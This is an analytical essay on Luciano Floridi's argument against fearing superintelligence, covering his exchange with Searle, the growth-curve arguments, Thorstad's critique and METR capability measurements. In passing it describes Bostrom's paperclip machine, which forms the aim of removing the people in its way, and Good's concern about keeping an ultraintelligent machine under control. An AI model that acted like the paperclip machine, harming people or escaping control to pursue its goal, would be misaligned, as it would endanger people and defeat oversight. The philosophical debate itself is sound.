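# Luciano Floridi's "Should we be afraid of AI?": the argument against fearing superintelligence

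## The essay and the debate it joined

Luciano Floridi, then professor of philosophy and ethics of information at the University of Oxford, published the essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* in the online magazine Aeon on 9 May 2016. He was joining a public argument about whether machines might one day become far cleverer than people and escape human control. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all said in the previous two years that this worried them, but Floridi thought the worry was misplaced.

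Floridi argues that "true AI", his name for a machine with a mind like the ones in films, is logically possible (its existence would involve no contradiction) but too implausible to worry about. He says existing AI performs tasks successfully, often better than people do, without understanding anything. He also argues that talk of superintelligent machines distracts people from the harm that humans can do with the technology they already have.

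### From Good's machine to the warnings of 2014

Floridi traces the computer-age form of the fear to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a cryptologist at Bletchley Park. In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

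In the passage, Good assumes a machine that already beats every human at everything intellectual and works out what would come next, leaving aside whether anyone can build it. He also assumes that there is enough left for each generation of machines to improve. AI-risk writers took up his proviso about docility. They argue that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe and that work to prevent it should start early.

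Nick Bostrom, also at Oxford, made the book-length case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He took part in a public question-and-answer session, *Science AMA Series* (Bostrom, 2014), as director of the Future of Humanity Institute. His best-known example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. Once it is superintelligent, it works out that people will get in its way and forms the further aim of removing them, without anyone giving it that aim and without needing to hate anyone.

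*Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022), a later revision of the essay, cites press reports of warnings about AI from Musk, Hawking and Gates. In October 2014, Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", compared building it to "summoning the demon", and suggested regulatory oversight. That December, Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015, Gates wrote on Reddit that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive if people managed it well, but that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern.

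Floridi mostly answers these celebrities. He never names Bostrom in the running text of his 2015 version. In 2022 he cites *Superintelligence* in a footnote, alongside Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), and refers readers to a review for the limits of both books. He does not rebut the paperclip argument step by step.

### Searle's review and Floridi's answer

The essay also grew out of a negative review. In the New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, the Berkeley philosopher John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* together with Floridi's own book of that year, *The Fourth Revolution*, and rejected both.

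Searle was famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a long set of instructions in English. Someone passes in a slip of paper with Chinese writing on it, and the man follows the instructions, copies out other characters and passes them back. To the people outside, this looks like a conversation, but the man understands none of it. Searle held that a computer running a program likewise has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (a grasp of what the symbols mean).

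In the review, Searle reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) sets out the distinction he relied on. Mountains and molecules are "observer independent" because they exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage are "observer relative" because they exist through people treating certain things as such. Searle put machine computation in the second group. On his view, when a person adds two and two, the adding really happens in that person's mind, but a pocket calculator goes through a series of electrical states that count as adding only because some conscious being can interpret them that way.

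Searle argued against Bostrom that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He concluded that the danger was not real, because a machine would need a real motive to set out to destroy humanity, a real motive requires consciousness, and computers are not conscious.

That last step drew quick objections. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, and that a computer driving a car can hurt people whether or not it is conscious. Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, made the point more carefully. He granted Searle everything about consciousness and used "z-desires" for whatever a computer has in place of desires. A chess program that tunes itself by playing thousands of games may come to favour doubling its rooks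 on the c-file, though no programmer told it to. It moves the rooks there even though it has only a z-desire to do so. Häggström asked why a paperclip machine could not form a similarly unplanned z-desire about people. This seems right as an answer to Searle, since the lack of a conscious motive does not by itself make a machine harmless. But it gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a machine, and Floridi held to that objection.

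Searle objected to computation as a route to a mind, but he did not say that people could never make one, a point his reputation tends to hide. He compared an artificial brain to an artificial heart in passages quoted at length in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017). A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, but an artificial heart does, without muscle tissue. An artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate the causal powers of a real one, perhaps in some quite different material.

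Searle's objection to Floridi was metaphysical. In *The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi describes people as living in an "infosphere", the whole environment of information in which people and digital systems act. Searle argued that information, like computation, depends on conscious minds and so cannot be what reality is made of. He added that Floridi "sees himself as the successor to Copernicus, Darwin, and Freud".

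In *Luciano Floridi responds to NYROB review of The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". He wrote that the revolution was Turing's and that he had never claimed it for himself. He said the smart technologies in his book were ordinary artefacts, "no cleverer than a toaster", that could not think or know anything. He had argued that people now conceive of the world as informational, not that the world in itself is. He also thought Searle's choice between "relative" and "absolute" was too crude, because many things are relational. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, though sand is never food. A train timetable likewise carries information, given the right kind of message and the right kind of reader.

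The New York Review of Books printed the letter with a rejoinder from Searle. He quoted the book's claim that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real", and said that Floridi's position was now either false or trivial, since every conceptualisation of the world is informational by definition. He found nothing in Turing that resembled Floridi's views. Floridi's metaphysical claim is a little more defensible than Searle allowed, because the passage Searle quoted makes it only "once we interpret the latter informationally". The two men hardly disagreed about AI, since both held that digital computers do not think.

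Floridi and Searle discussed AI in person at a conference that the New York Review of Books Foundation and the foundation Fritt Ord ran on 20–21 October 2016. Floridi circulated the recording in *A discussion about AI between John Searle and Luciano Floridi*. At the conference, Searle told Ny Tid that he sometimes lectured to Google employees and told them they were talking nonsense.

### The versions

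The quarrel with Searle shaped the first version of the essay, in the spring 2015 issue of the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers. Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L*, complained that Searle had taken him for a believer in true AI. Explain the sensible view to someone like Searle, he wrote, and "he will crucify you together with all the other Singularitarians". The article supplies what the exchange of letters had lacked, a map with two opposite errors on it and Floridi standing between them. (H.A.L. stands for "Humanity At Large", which Floridi thinks is the real problem, as against HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*.)

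Floridi (2016) followed with a Financial Times column on 25 January 2016, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, in which he argued only against those who fear superintelligence. He called Musk "mistaken" and anxieties about superintelligent machines "scientifically unjustified", but did not mention the people who think computers can never think. A week later The Next Web (2016) ran a reply that put him among "Mickey Mouse philosophers". Its main argument was that something may still happen even though it has not happened yet, which Floridi had never denied.

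The Aeon essay of May 2016 returned to dividing the debate into two sides, but first discussed Good, the celebrities and a recent news story. Others had also thought of its central comparison with religion. *The Singularians*, a blog post dated the same day and part of the series *Future of AI 5* (2016), made broadly the same comparison, and its author later added a note crediting Floridi's 2015 article.

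The 2022 revision appeared in the Italian journal *Lavoro Diritti Europa*. It dates from mid-June at the earliest, because Floridi links to a Guardian story of 12 June about a Google engineer who thought a chatbot was sentient. He therefore wrote his fullest statement of the argument with OpenAI's earlier language model GPT-3 in mind, shortly before the company released ChatGPT at the end of November. He probably prepared the text as a book chapter, since he mentions "the preface to this book" near the end and lists *The Ethics of AI* as forthcoming from Oxford University Press. That book came out in 2023 as *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, but the mention of a preface does not establish that the chapter was included, so the 2022 text is best cited as an article.

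Floridi's verdict on fears of superintelligence stayed the same from 2015 to 2022, but his tone changed. In 2015 he called the concern "laughable" and "irresponsibly distracting". In Aeon he wrote that people "should not lose sleep" over it. By 2022 he found it neither funny nor merely irritating, and again called it "irresponsibly distracting".

### The argument of the essay, in order

Floridi opens by comparing the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building. A visitor can panic about monsters, which represent ultraintelligent machines, or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture, which represents everything that can go wrong with ordinary technology. He quotes Good, Hawking, Gates and Musk, then contrasts their statements with the example of a chatbot called Tay.

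Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, less than seven weeks before the essay appeared. Tay was supposed to grow smarter by talking to people. Users fed it abuse, it began to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it down after 16 hours. Floridi writes that it "worked no better than kitchen paper", soaking up whatever people poured on it, and adds, "This is the state of AI today." Tay is a fair example of a system that did harm without meaning anything by it, but it is weak evidence about the whole field, since it was one product and a notorious failure. In 2022 Floridi nonetheless extended the claim to "any realistically foreseeable future".

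Next come the two "Churches". Philosophers like dichotomies, Floridi says, and the debate about AI has split into believers and disbelievers in true AI. He means HAL, Data from *Star Trek* or Samantha from *Her*, and not the Roomba in his living room. (The 2022 revision equates true AI with artificial general intelligence, a term that many people now use for something much less like a film character.) The believers are the Singularitarians, after the Singularity, the supposed turning point at which machine intelligence overtakes the human kind. Floridi credits them with three "dogmas":

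1. Someone is likely to create an artificial ultraintelligence in the foreseeable future.
2. Humanity runs a major risk of falling under its domination.
3. The present generation has a primary responsibility to make sure that the Singularity either does not happen or turns out to be benign.

In 2022 Floridi loosened the first dogma to say that ultraintelligence is "likely or at least not impossible". In the same article he insists that "impossible" is a logical concept and that true AI is logically possible, so by that standard he accepts the weaker half of the dogma himself. The 2015 and 2016 wording, which says only "likely", better distinguishes his opponents' view from his own.

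He calls these beliefs dogmas because he thinks they work like a religion. The 2015 and 2022 versions list the resemblances: good against evil, an approaching apocalypse, the call to act before it is too late, and a promise of salvation. In Aeon, he writes that Singularitarianism is irrefutable because it is "unconstrained by reason and evidence". New Savanna's *Philosophy doesn't do nuance* (2017) says he "hits pay dirt" with that line. But the comparison is about how people hold a belief and leaves open whether the belief is true. Floridi addresses that question with separate arguments about what "could" means, extrapolating from present machines, and exponential growth.

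The disbelievers, or AItheists, believe that AI is just computers, and that computers are just Turing machines, instances of the abstract model with which Turing described step-by-step computation. Turing machines, they argue, are only "syntactic engines", which cannot think, know or be conscious. They conclude that there is no AI and so no problem it could cause, and that everyone can, as Floridi puts it in 2015, "relax and enjoy all these wonderful electric gadgets". Floridi alludes to Searle by including Chinese among the languages that computers supposedly cannot understand, though what Searle wrote about artificial brains does not entirely fit the AItheists' position.

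Floridi concludes that both Churches are mistaken. He cites Turing's 1950 remark that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", then more or less answers it by saying that our machines are not conscious or intelligent. The sentence people remember comes between these two points and reads, in the Aeon text, "True AI is not logically impossible, but it is utterly implausible." The headline has "both logically possible and utterly implausible", and a page of admiring excerpts credits that version to him in its title, *True AI is both logically possible and utterly implausible says Luciano Floridi*. The two versions are logically equivalent but differ in emphasis, because Floridi's double negative concedes a point to the believers and the headline makes that concession half of the thesis.

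Floridi (2016) then turns to what he thinks does matter, a "fourth revolution" in how people see themselves now that machines outperform them without thinking. He closes with recommendations for putting AI to good use.

Floridi claims a middle ground between the two Churches, but he is closer to the AItheists. In 2015 he admitted that there was "much I agree about with Searle's AItheism", and in 2022 he stated much of their view as his own, writing that machines are all versions of a Turing machine and that nobody seems able to explain how a conscious, intelligent being could emerge from one. Unlike the AItheists, he refuses to call true AI impossible and, above all, to conclude that machines without minds raise no serious questions. He agrees with the Singularitarians only that true AI is logically possible.

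## Why Floridi held that true AI is possible but implausible

Floridi makes his case against the Singularitarians in short arguments, several of them jokes. He first examines the logic of their warnings, then asks whether anything in present technology leads towards a machine that surpasses people.

### Four Horsemen and a teapot

People who warn about superintelligence often argue that humanity would be in deep trouble if such a machine appeared. Floridi accepted this in 2015, but he wrote that humanity would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, and nobody makes plans for them. A conditional claim can be true even if its condition is never met. In the Financial Times, he used the same comparison to dismiss Hawking's remark that full AI could end the human race.

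The logic is fine, but Floridi concedes a lot by using it. In 2022 he even corrected Hawking for being too mild, since superintelligence would mean deep trouble and "not merely 'could'". AI-risk writers usually have to work hard to get a sceptic to grant that much. The remaining dispute is about how likely such a machine is, and on that question the Horsemen are a poor comparison, because nobody is trying to produce them. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, a month before the column appeared, with the stated goal of advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit. Andrew Keen mentioned this in his reply to the column, *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (The Next Web, 2016).

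Floridi thinks that when Singularitarians discuss likelihood, they offer only a very weak "could". He grants that an artificial superintelligence could develop, in the sense that nobody has found a contradiction in the idea. But "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being" is possible in that sense too, whereas someone who already feels unwell has a reason to say "I could be sick tomorrow". Similarly, an unknown relative could have died this morning and left you ten million dollars, but that possibility doesn't justify spending the money.

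In 2022 Floridi added Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot that orbits the sun between Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to see. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but that is no reason to believe it does. He also contrasted the sense in which an earthquake could happen in Japan with the sense in which you could be the first immortal human. He said he would change his mind if someone showed that current or foreseeable computer science made ultraintelligence "even remotely plausible".

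Floridi is right that the mere possibility of true AI is no reason to take it seriously. A colleague told him that we should take the Singularity seriously because people once thought flying was impossible. Floridi rightly pointed out that the same reasoning would support a belief in immortality.

But a wide range of probabilities lies between "no contradiction" and "likely", and most risks that people prepare for fall within it. Floridi's own example of an earthquake is one of them. A destructive earthquake in a given Japanese town in a given year is unlikely, but the town still has a building code. To dismiss true AI, Floridi would have to show that its probability is close to the teapot's and far below the earthquake's, and he gives no way of estimating it.

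Floridi's opponents had tried to estimate how likely machines are to match or surpass human intelligence. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a 2003 reply to critics, Bostrom argued that people should assign "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts. The median answer among highly cited AI researchers was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

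Floridi puts little trust in expert predictions. Gates said in 2004 that spam would be solved in two years, and Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, had to liquefy and drink an article in which he had forecast the collapse of the internet. These failures are a decent reason to discount a survey of experts, but an equally good reason to discount Floridi's own judgment that true AI is "utterly implausible", since that is one expert's forecast, given without a probability.

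In *The Singularity*, a response to commentators on his own article about the subject, the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that even a 1% chance of a singularity within the century would justify having about a hundred people think about it. A sceptic can respond by arguing that the threat is improbable, as Agar (2016) does in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. Agar accepts that progress in AI raises problems nobody can solve at present, but he distinguishes those that people can rationally expect to solve from the others. Floridi needs to show that the threat is improbable too, but he mostly argues that it is merely possible.

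Keen's reply did little to press the point. He relied on "the unrelenting logic of Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and on a list of worried people that included Musk, Hawking and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Fame in physics or software is weak evidence about AI, and the number of transistors on a chip doesn't determine what people will manage to do with them. Keen's better objection was that Floridi had drawn a sweeping conclusion from one silly answer by a chatbot in a contest.

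Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI risk, replied to Floridi in 2016 (volume 15, number 2, pages 9 to 11) in the newsletter that had published the 2015 article. He gave the reference in a comment on *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015), a running list of such exchanges.

### The top of the tree

Floridi says some people start from real problems with existing machines, such as job losses and stray drones, and jump to the fear that their next Honda Civic will have a mind of its own. He sees no route from being able to park in a tight spot to becoming a hostile ultraintelligence. He told readers of the Financial Times that existing smart technologies are no more a step towards full AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. Each branch brings the climber nearer to the moon, but the climber can go no further than the top of the tree.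 In 2022 he credited the image, a little uncertainly, to Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher best known for his criticism of early AI research.

That year he also made the point with arithmetic, arguing that current machines have "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and that adding any number of zeros still gives zero.

We know roughly how tall trees grow and how far away the moon is, but how far AI can progress is the question in dispute, so the tree analogy illustrates Floridi's conclusion without supporting it. The analogy with adding zeros has a similar problem. A single nerve cell is no more intelligent than an abacus, so if zeros could never add up to anything, a brain made of billions of nerve cells would not be intelligent either. Floridi could answer that a brain's intelligence depends on how its cells work together, but the same might be true of a machine's.

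There is now some evidence about how far current AI can go. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model may need far less time.

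From 2019 to 2025, AI models' longest time horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at about five hours in January 2026 and about 12 hours by March. In November, after METR had added much longer tasks to its tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving fast.

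By March the best models could do nearly all of METR's existing tasks, so the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, a bias the recalculation could not test.

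Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with the trend. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

None of this looks like AI progress reaching its limit, but the progress does look somewhat uneven. The fast gains have come where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

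Floridi can accept the whole record of AI's progress. In 2022 he expected machines to take over more and more tasks, including some "beyond our abilities", and he could say that the tree is taller than most people thought but still doesn't lead to the moon. The moon then stands for having a mind. But Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by its performance in "all the intellectual activities" of people, and by that measure, success at longer and harder intellectual tasks is progress towards one. The danger may not depend on reaching Floridi's moon. J. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths in London, thinks there are strong grounds for believing that computers will never replicate all human cognitive faculties, but that such limited machines may still threaten humanity's existence.

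### Turkeys and ceilings

Floridi says that singularitarians who run out of other arguments turn to mathematics, usually Moore's law. In the Financial Times he replied briefly that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence. His longer reply, about exponential growth, borrows a Thanksgiving joke from The Economist of November 2014. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds in 2014. If the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000 years.

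The sums are sound. Growth from 13.2 to 30 pounds over 85 years is just under 1% a year. Another 150 years at that rate multiplies the weight by about 4.3 and gives a bird of about 128 pounds. After 6,000 years the turkey would weigh roughly thirty times as much as the Earth. Nobody expects this, because growth that looks exponential for a while may be the early part of an S-shaped curve. The standard example is the logistic curve:

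$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \frac{K - x_0}{x_0}\,e^{-rt}}$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting size, $r$ is the initial growth rate and $K$ is the ceiling. The relative growth rate at any moment is $r(1 - x/K)$. While $x$ is small compared with $K$, $1 - x/K$ is close to 1 and the curve is almost indistinguishable from the exponential $x_0 e^{rt}$, so nobody can estimate $K$ from the early data.

Suppose that an ability starts at 1 and at first doubles every period, and that human level is 10,000. The table compares unlimited growth with two logistic curves, one that levels off well below human level and one far above it.

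| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | about 31,700 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | about 512,000 |

After five periods the curves differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By the fifteenth, one has stalled at a tenth of human level while the other has reached three times human level. Both are sigmoid, a shape Floridi says growth curves can easily take.

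His point therefore refutes the claim that growth must go on forever, but not the claim that growth will carry machines past human level before it stops, which is all that the warnings require. People are confident about the limit on a turkey's growth because they know something about the bodies of birds. To make the same argument about AI, Floridi would need a reason to place the limit at or below human level, and he does not offer one.

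### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a much more careful case for slower growth. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, which Floridi would not. But he rejects the next stage of Good's story, in which self-improving machines get smarter at an accelerating rate until they exceed people by about as much as people exceed mice.

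Bostrom's model of that stage divides the design effort going into a system by the difficulty of improving it:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

If optimization power (the effort, weighted by quality) rises in proportion to intelligence $I$ and recalcitrance (the difficulty) stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers a case in which a more intelligent system is easier to improve, with recalcitrance falling as $1/I$. The growth rate is then proportional to $I^2$, and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

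Thorstad replies that a claim this strong needs a great deal of evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers sustained Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by adding large amounts of labour and capital while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold.

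Improvement also runs into limits of energy, money and physics, and a single slow step can hold up everything else. If a share $p$ of the work speeds up by a factor $s$ and the rest does not, the whole speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With nine-tenths of the work sped up without limit, the whole process still goes only ten times faster.

Floridi also gives a historical warning against extrapolating growth, which is a better example than the turkeys. A well-known model from 1960 fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The population now looks likely to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

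Thorstad's last argument is less secure. He notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance measures such as Elo ratings, which rank chess and Go players. But each 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, so nobody can say whether AI "really" improves exponentially. This equally weakens Thorstad's claim of linear growth and any claim of explosive growth in intelligence based on METR's doubling times.

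The point about ideas getting harder to find is stronger, but chip firms kept transistor counts doubling for decades by adding researchers. AI that can do research could add a great many more. Thorstad replies that the difficulty lies in the problems and not in the researchers, but this doesn't establish whether the added research would be enough to offset the growing difficulty.

By late 2026 this had become partly a question about what was happening inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. Newsroom America reports that METR found the pace of AI progress there may have doubled. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also said that much of that evidence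 could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

If the estimate is about right, Good's premise that machines can help to design better machines has come true in a modest form, far short of an explosion. In the formula above, a twofold gain requires only half of the work to become very fast, and Thorstad could accept it without changing his view. It is hard to reconcile with Floridi's view that current technology is no step at all towards the kind of machine Good described. The tenfold limit in Thorstad's example would still mean ten years of progress in one year.

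### Building without a theory of the brain

Floridi's remaining argument against the plausibility of true AI is that "We have no idea how we might begin to engineer it", partly because people understand so little about their own brains and intelligence. This argument appears in the Aeon version, as excerpted in *True AI is both logically possible and utterly implausible says Luciano Floridi*. In an interview with Vilaça and Karasinski (2024), in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*, he compared creating true AI to building a solar system. He still grants that true AI is logically possible but denies that anyone has a plan for building it.

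The argument depends on the assumption that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build something that does its work. Language models are a counterexample. Engineers train a network with billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next word (or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, changing the numbers slightly after each prediction to improve the next. The network is loosely based on what biologists know about nerve cells, but nobody needed a theory of the brain to build it, and nobody wrote down the rules by which it produces an essay or a working program.

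AI companies routinely make language models while only partly understanding how they work, whereas astronomers have a fair idea of how solar systems form but nobody can make one.

By 2022 Floridi had co-written an article about GPT-3, and he took the model as more evidence that "machines keep being just machines". If true AI requires consciousness, the success of language models does not show that anyone knows how to build it. But his argument was meant to show that nobody need worry about an ultraintelligence, and that depends on what machines can do, whether or not they are conscious.

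His argument from ignorance has some force in a narrower form. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a program can run a test or check a proof. It is much harder when success is vague or takes years to show, as when choosing a promising research direction. Engineers do not need a theory of how people solve a problem as long as they can recognise a solution. But they often cannot recognise good judgement, at least not cheaply or automatically, and METR found models weakest in this area. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

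## Machines that act without intelligence

Floridi expects machines to keep improving but does not fear superintelligence, because he thinks they succeed without being intelligent at all. He explained how this is possible in every version of the essay and has continued to defend that explanation since ChatGPT was released.

### The fourth revolution

In 1917 Sigmund Freud listed three blows that science had dealt to human vanity. Copernicus removed people from the centre of the universe, Darwin put them among the other animals, and Freud himself argued that they were not fully in charge of their own minds. Floridi adds a fourth, which he credits to Turing. People are no longer at the centre of the infosphere, because they share it with machines that outperform them at more and more tasks.

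In 2015 Floridi gave chess and shopping as examples. People thought they were smart because they could play chess, but a phone now plays better than a master. Devices "as thick as a plank" can also predict what people will buy, though people thought they were free because they could buy whatever they wished. Floridi complained that a BBC animation about his idea ended by equating "better at accomplishing tasks" with "better at thinking", a claim he had never made.

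New Savanna compares this with a 1990 article that the blog's author wrote with David Hays. They called a chess game between a program and a human master as silly as a race between a train and a stagecoach. They thought people took such contests seriously because they wanted a special ability to justify their importance. Floridi would agree, but Hays and his co-author also expected that technology would eventually do whatever only people could do before. The fourth revolution is compatible with that forecast, since it sets no limit on what machines will be able to do.

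### Building the world around the machine

Floridi argues that unintelligent machines succeed because people "envelop" them, reshaping the environment until a simple machine can cope with it. He told readers of the Financial Times that car manufacturers build an artificial environment around industrial robots rather than sending them out into the world. He thinks people have done the same to much of the world by filling it with sensors, applications and data, so that memory now works better than intelligence for landing an aircraft or finding the quickest way home.

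In an interview published in 2024, Floridi said he constantly watched his new car, which could steer itself, because he did not believe it had any intelligence. The car depended on satellites and the white lines of a properly marked road, and would not be able to steer itself along an open path in rural Brazil. He also saw a danger in enveloping. If Rio de Janeiro rebuilt its streets to suit driverless cars, children playing and people walking their dogs might no longer fit in.

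This account fits factories well and cars fairly well. It fits language models less well, because they were trained on writing that people had put online for one another, and nobody had redesigned English to make it easier for them. Floridi can call this an envelope too, but it then includes most of what office workers read and write, along with the websites and programming tools they use, so it hardly confines a machine to narrow tasks.

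### What makes it an agent

In the 2024 interview, Floridi described an agent as something that interacts with the world and makes a difference to it, learns from the results, and can change its own rules to do better next time. A river carves out a valley but learns nothing from doing so. A person does all three and also understands what they mean. Floridi places AI between the river and the person, and says it has no grasp of meaning, relevance or context. Until recently, success in that middle ground required at least the biological intelligence of a cat catching a mouse.

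Language models fit the three marks a little awkwardly. A model learns mostly during training, which engineers set up and run, and its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can respond to corrections within a conversation, but whether this counts as changing its own rules is debatable. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) pointed to the reinforcement learning that helped ChatGPT outdo GPT-3, and said that people had "liberated agency from intelligence".

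Philosophers have questioned both parts of Floridi's claim that these machines act without intelligence. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) examines whether language models are agents at all. Van Lier, of the University of Konstanz, agrees with Floridi that the models raise new philosophical problems but disputes that they lack intelligence.

### Clean dishes and white jigsaw pieces

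Floridi's favourite comparison for AI is a dishwasher. A guest who sees clean plates on Floridi's table cannot tell whether Floridi or the machine washed them, but it would be foolish to conclude that the two are the same kind of thing or wash dishes in the same way. He draws the same lesson from a poem that either a person or ChatGPT could have written.

In an interview published by Public Seminar in June 2025, Floridi added a jigsaw analogy. An AI system and a person face each other through a transparent screen, on which the machine assembles a million-piece puzzle of Raphael's *The School of Athens*. The person sees figures and sky take shape and assumes that whoever is placing the pieces knows what they depict. The machine sees only the blank white backs and fits the pieces together by their outlines. Floridi says language models likewise work on the form of text without access to its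 meaning. He says one can infer "nothing, and I mean nothing" about the process from the finished product.

Floridi is right that different processes can give the same result, but he goes too far in saying that the result shows "nothing" about the process. Clean plates show that whatever washed them can remove grease. The jigsaw example also works only because each piece's outline determines where it goes. If many pieces had the same outline but different pictures, a machine that saw only the backs could not tell where to put them.

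In the Financial Times, Floridi described a question from the 2015 Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition. A judge said that a car would not go into a parking space because "it was too small", and asked what "it" was. If "small" is changed to "big", the answer changes from the space to the car, although the grammar stays the same. The program that won that year's consolation prize replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. In 2023 Floridi asked ChatGPT a similar question, the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and called its answer "kindly idiotic". Language models now routinely answer questions like these correctly.

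Floridi can reply that the models have only learned subtler patterns. He partly expected this improvement, remarking in 2023 that such errors tend not to last. But if every success counts as more syntax, no success could count as understanding. His thesis is then a claim about what "understanding" means, and people cannot use it to predict what a machine will fail to do.

In 2023, Floridi compared language models to mediocre students who take a little from each of a dozen references and produce something coherent "without having understood much or added anything". He also called the models brittle because they failed suddenly and badly, and said they were not a step towards science-fiction AI. He thought the label "stochastic parrots" was only partly right, because the models recombine what they have absorbed in new ways.

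### Turing machines and what they cannot do

If we can't infer the process from its results, Floridi needs another reason to say that the process involves no intelligence, and he takes one from the theory of computation. A Turing machine reads one symbol at a time from a tape, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. Every existing computer, including one running a language model, can do only what some Turing machine could do given enough time and tape. Floridi told the Financial Times that such a machine has no understanding and "lacks the intelligence even of a mouse".

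The description of the machine is correct, but the conclusion also assumes that nothing can understand merely by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle assumed this too, and Floridi endorsed Searle's Chinese room argument in the 2024 interview. In 2022, Floridi complained that nobody can explain how a mind could emerge from a Turing machine. That gives the assumption little support, since nobody can fully explain how a mind emerges from a brain either.

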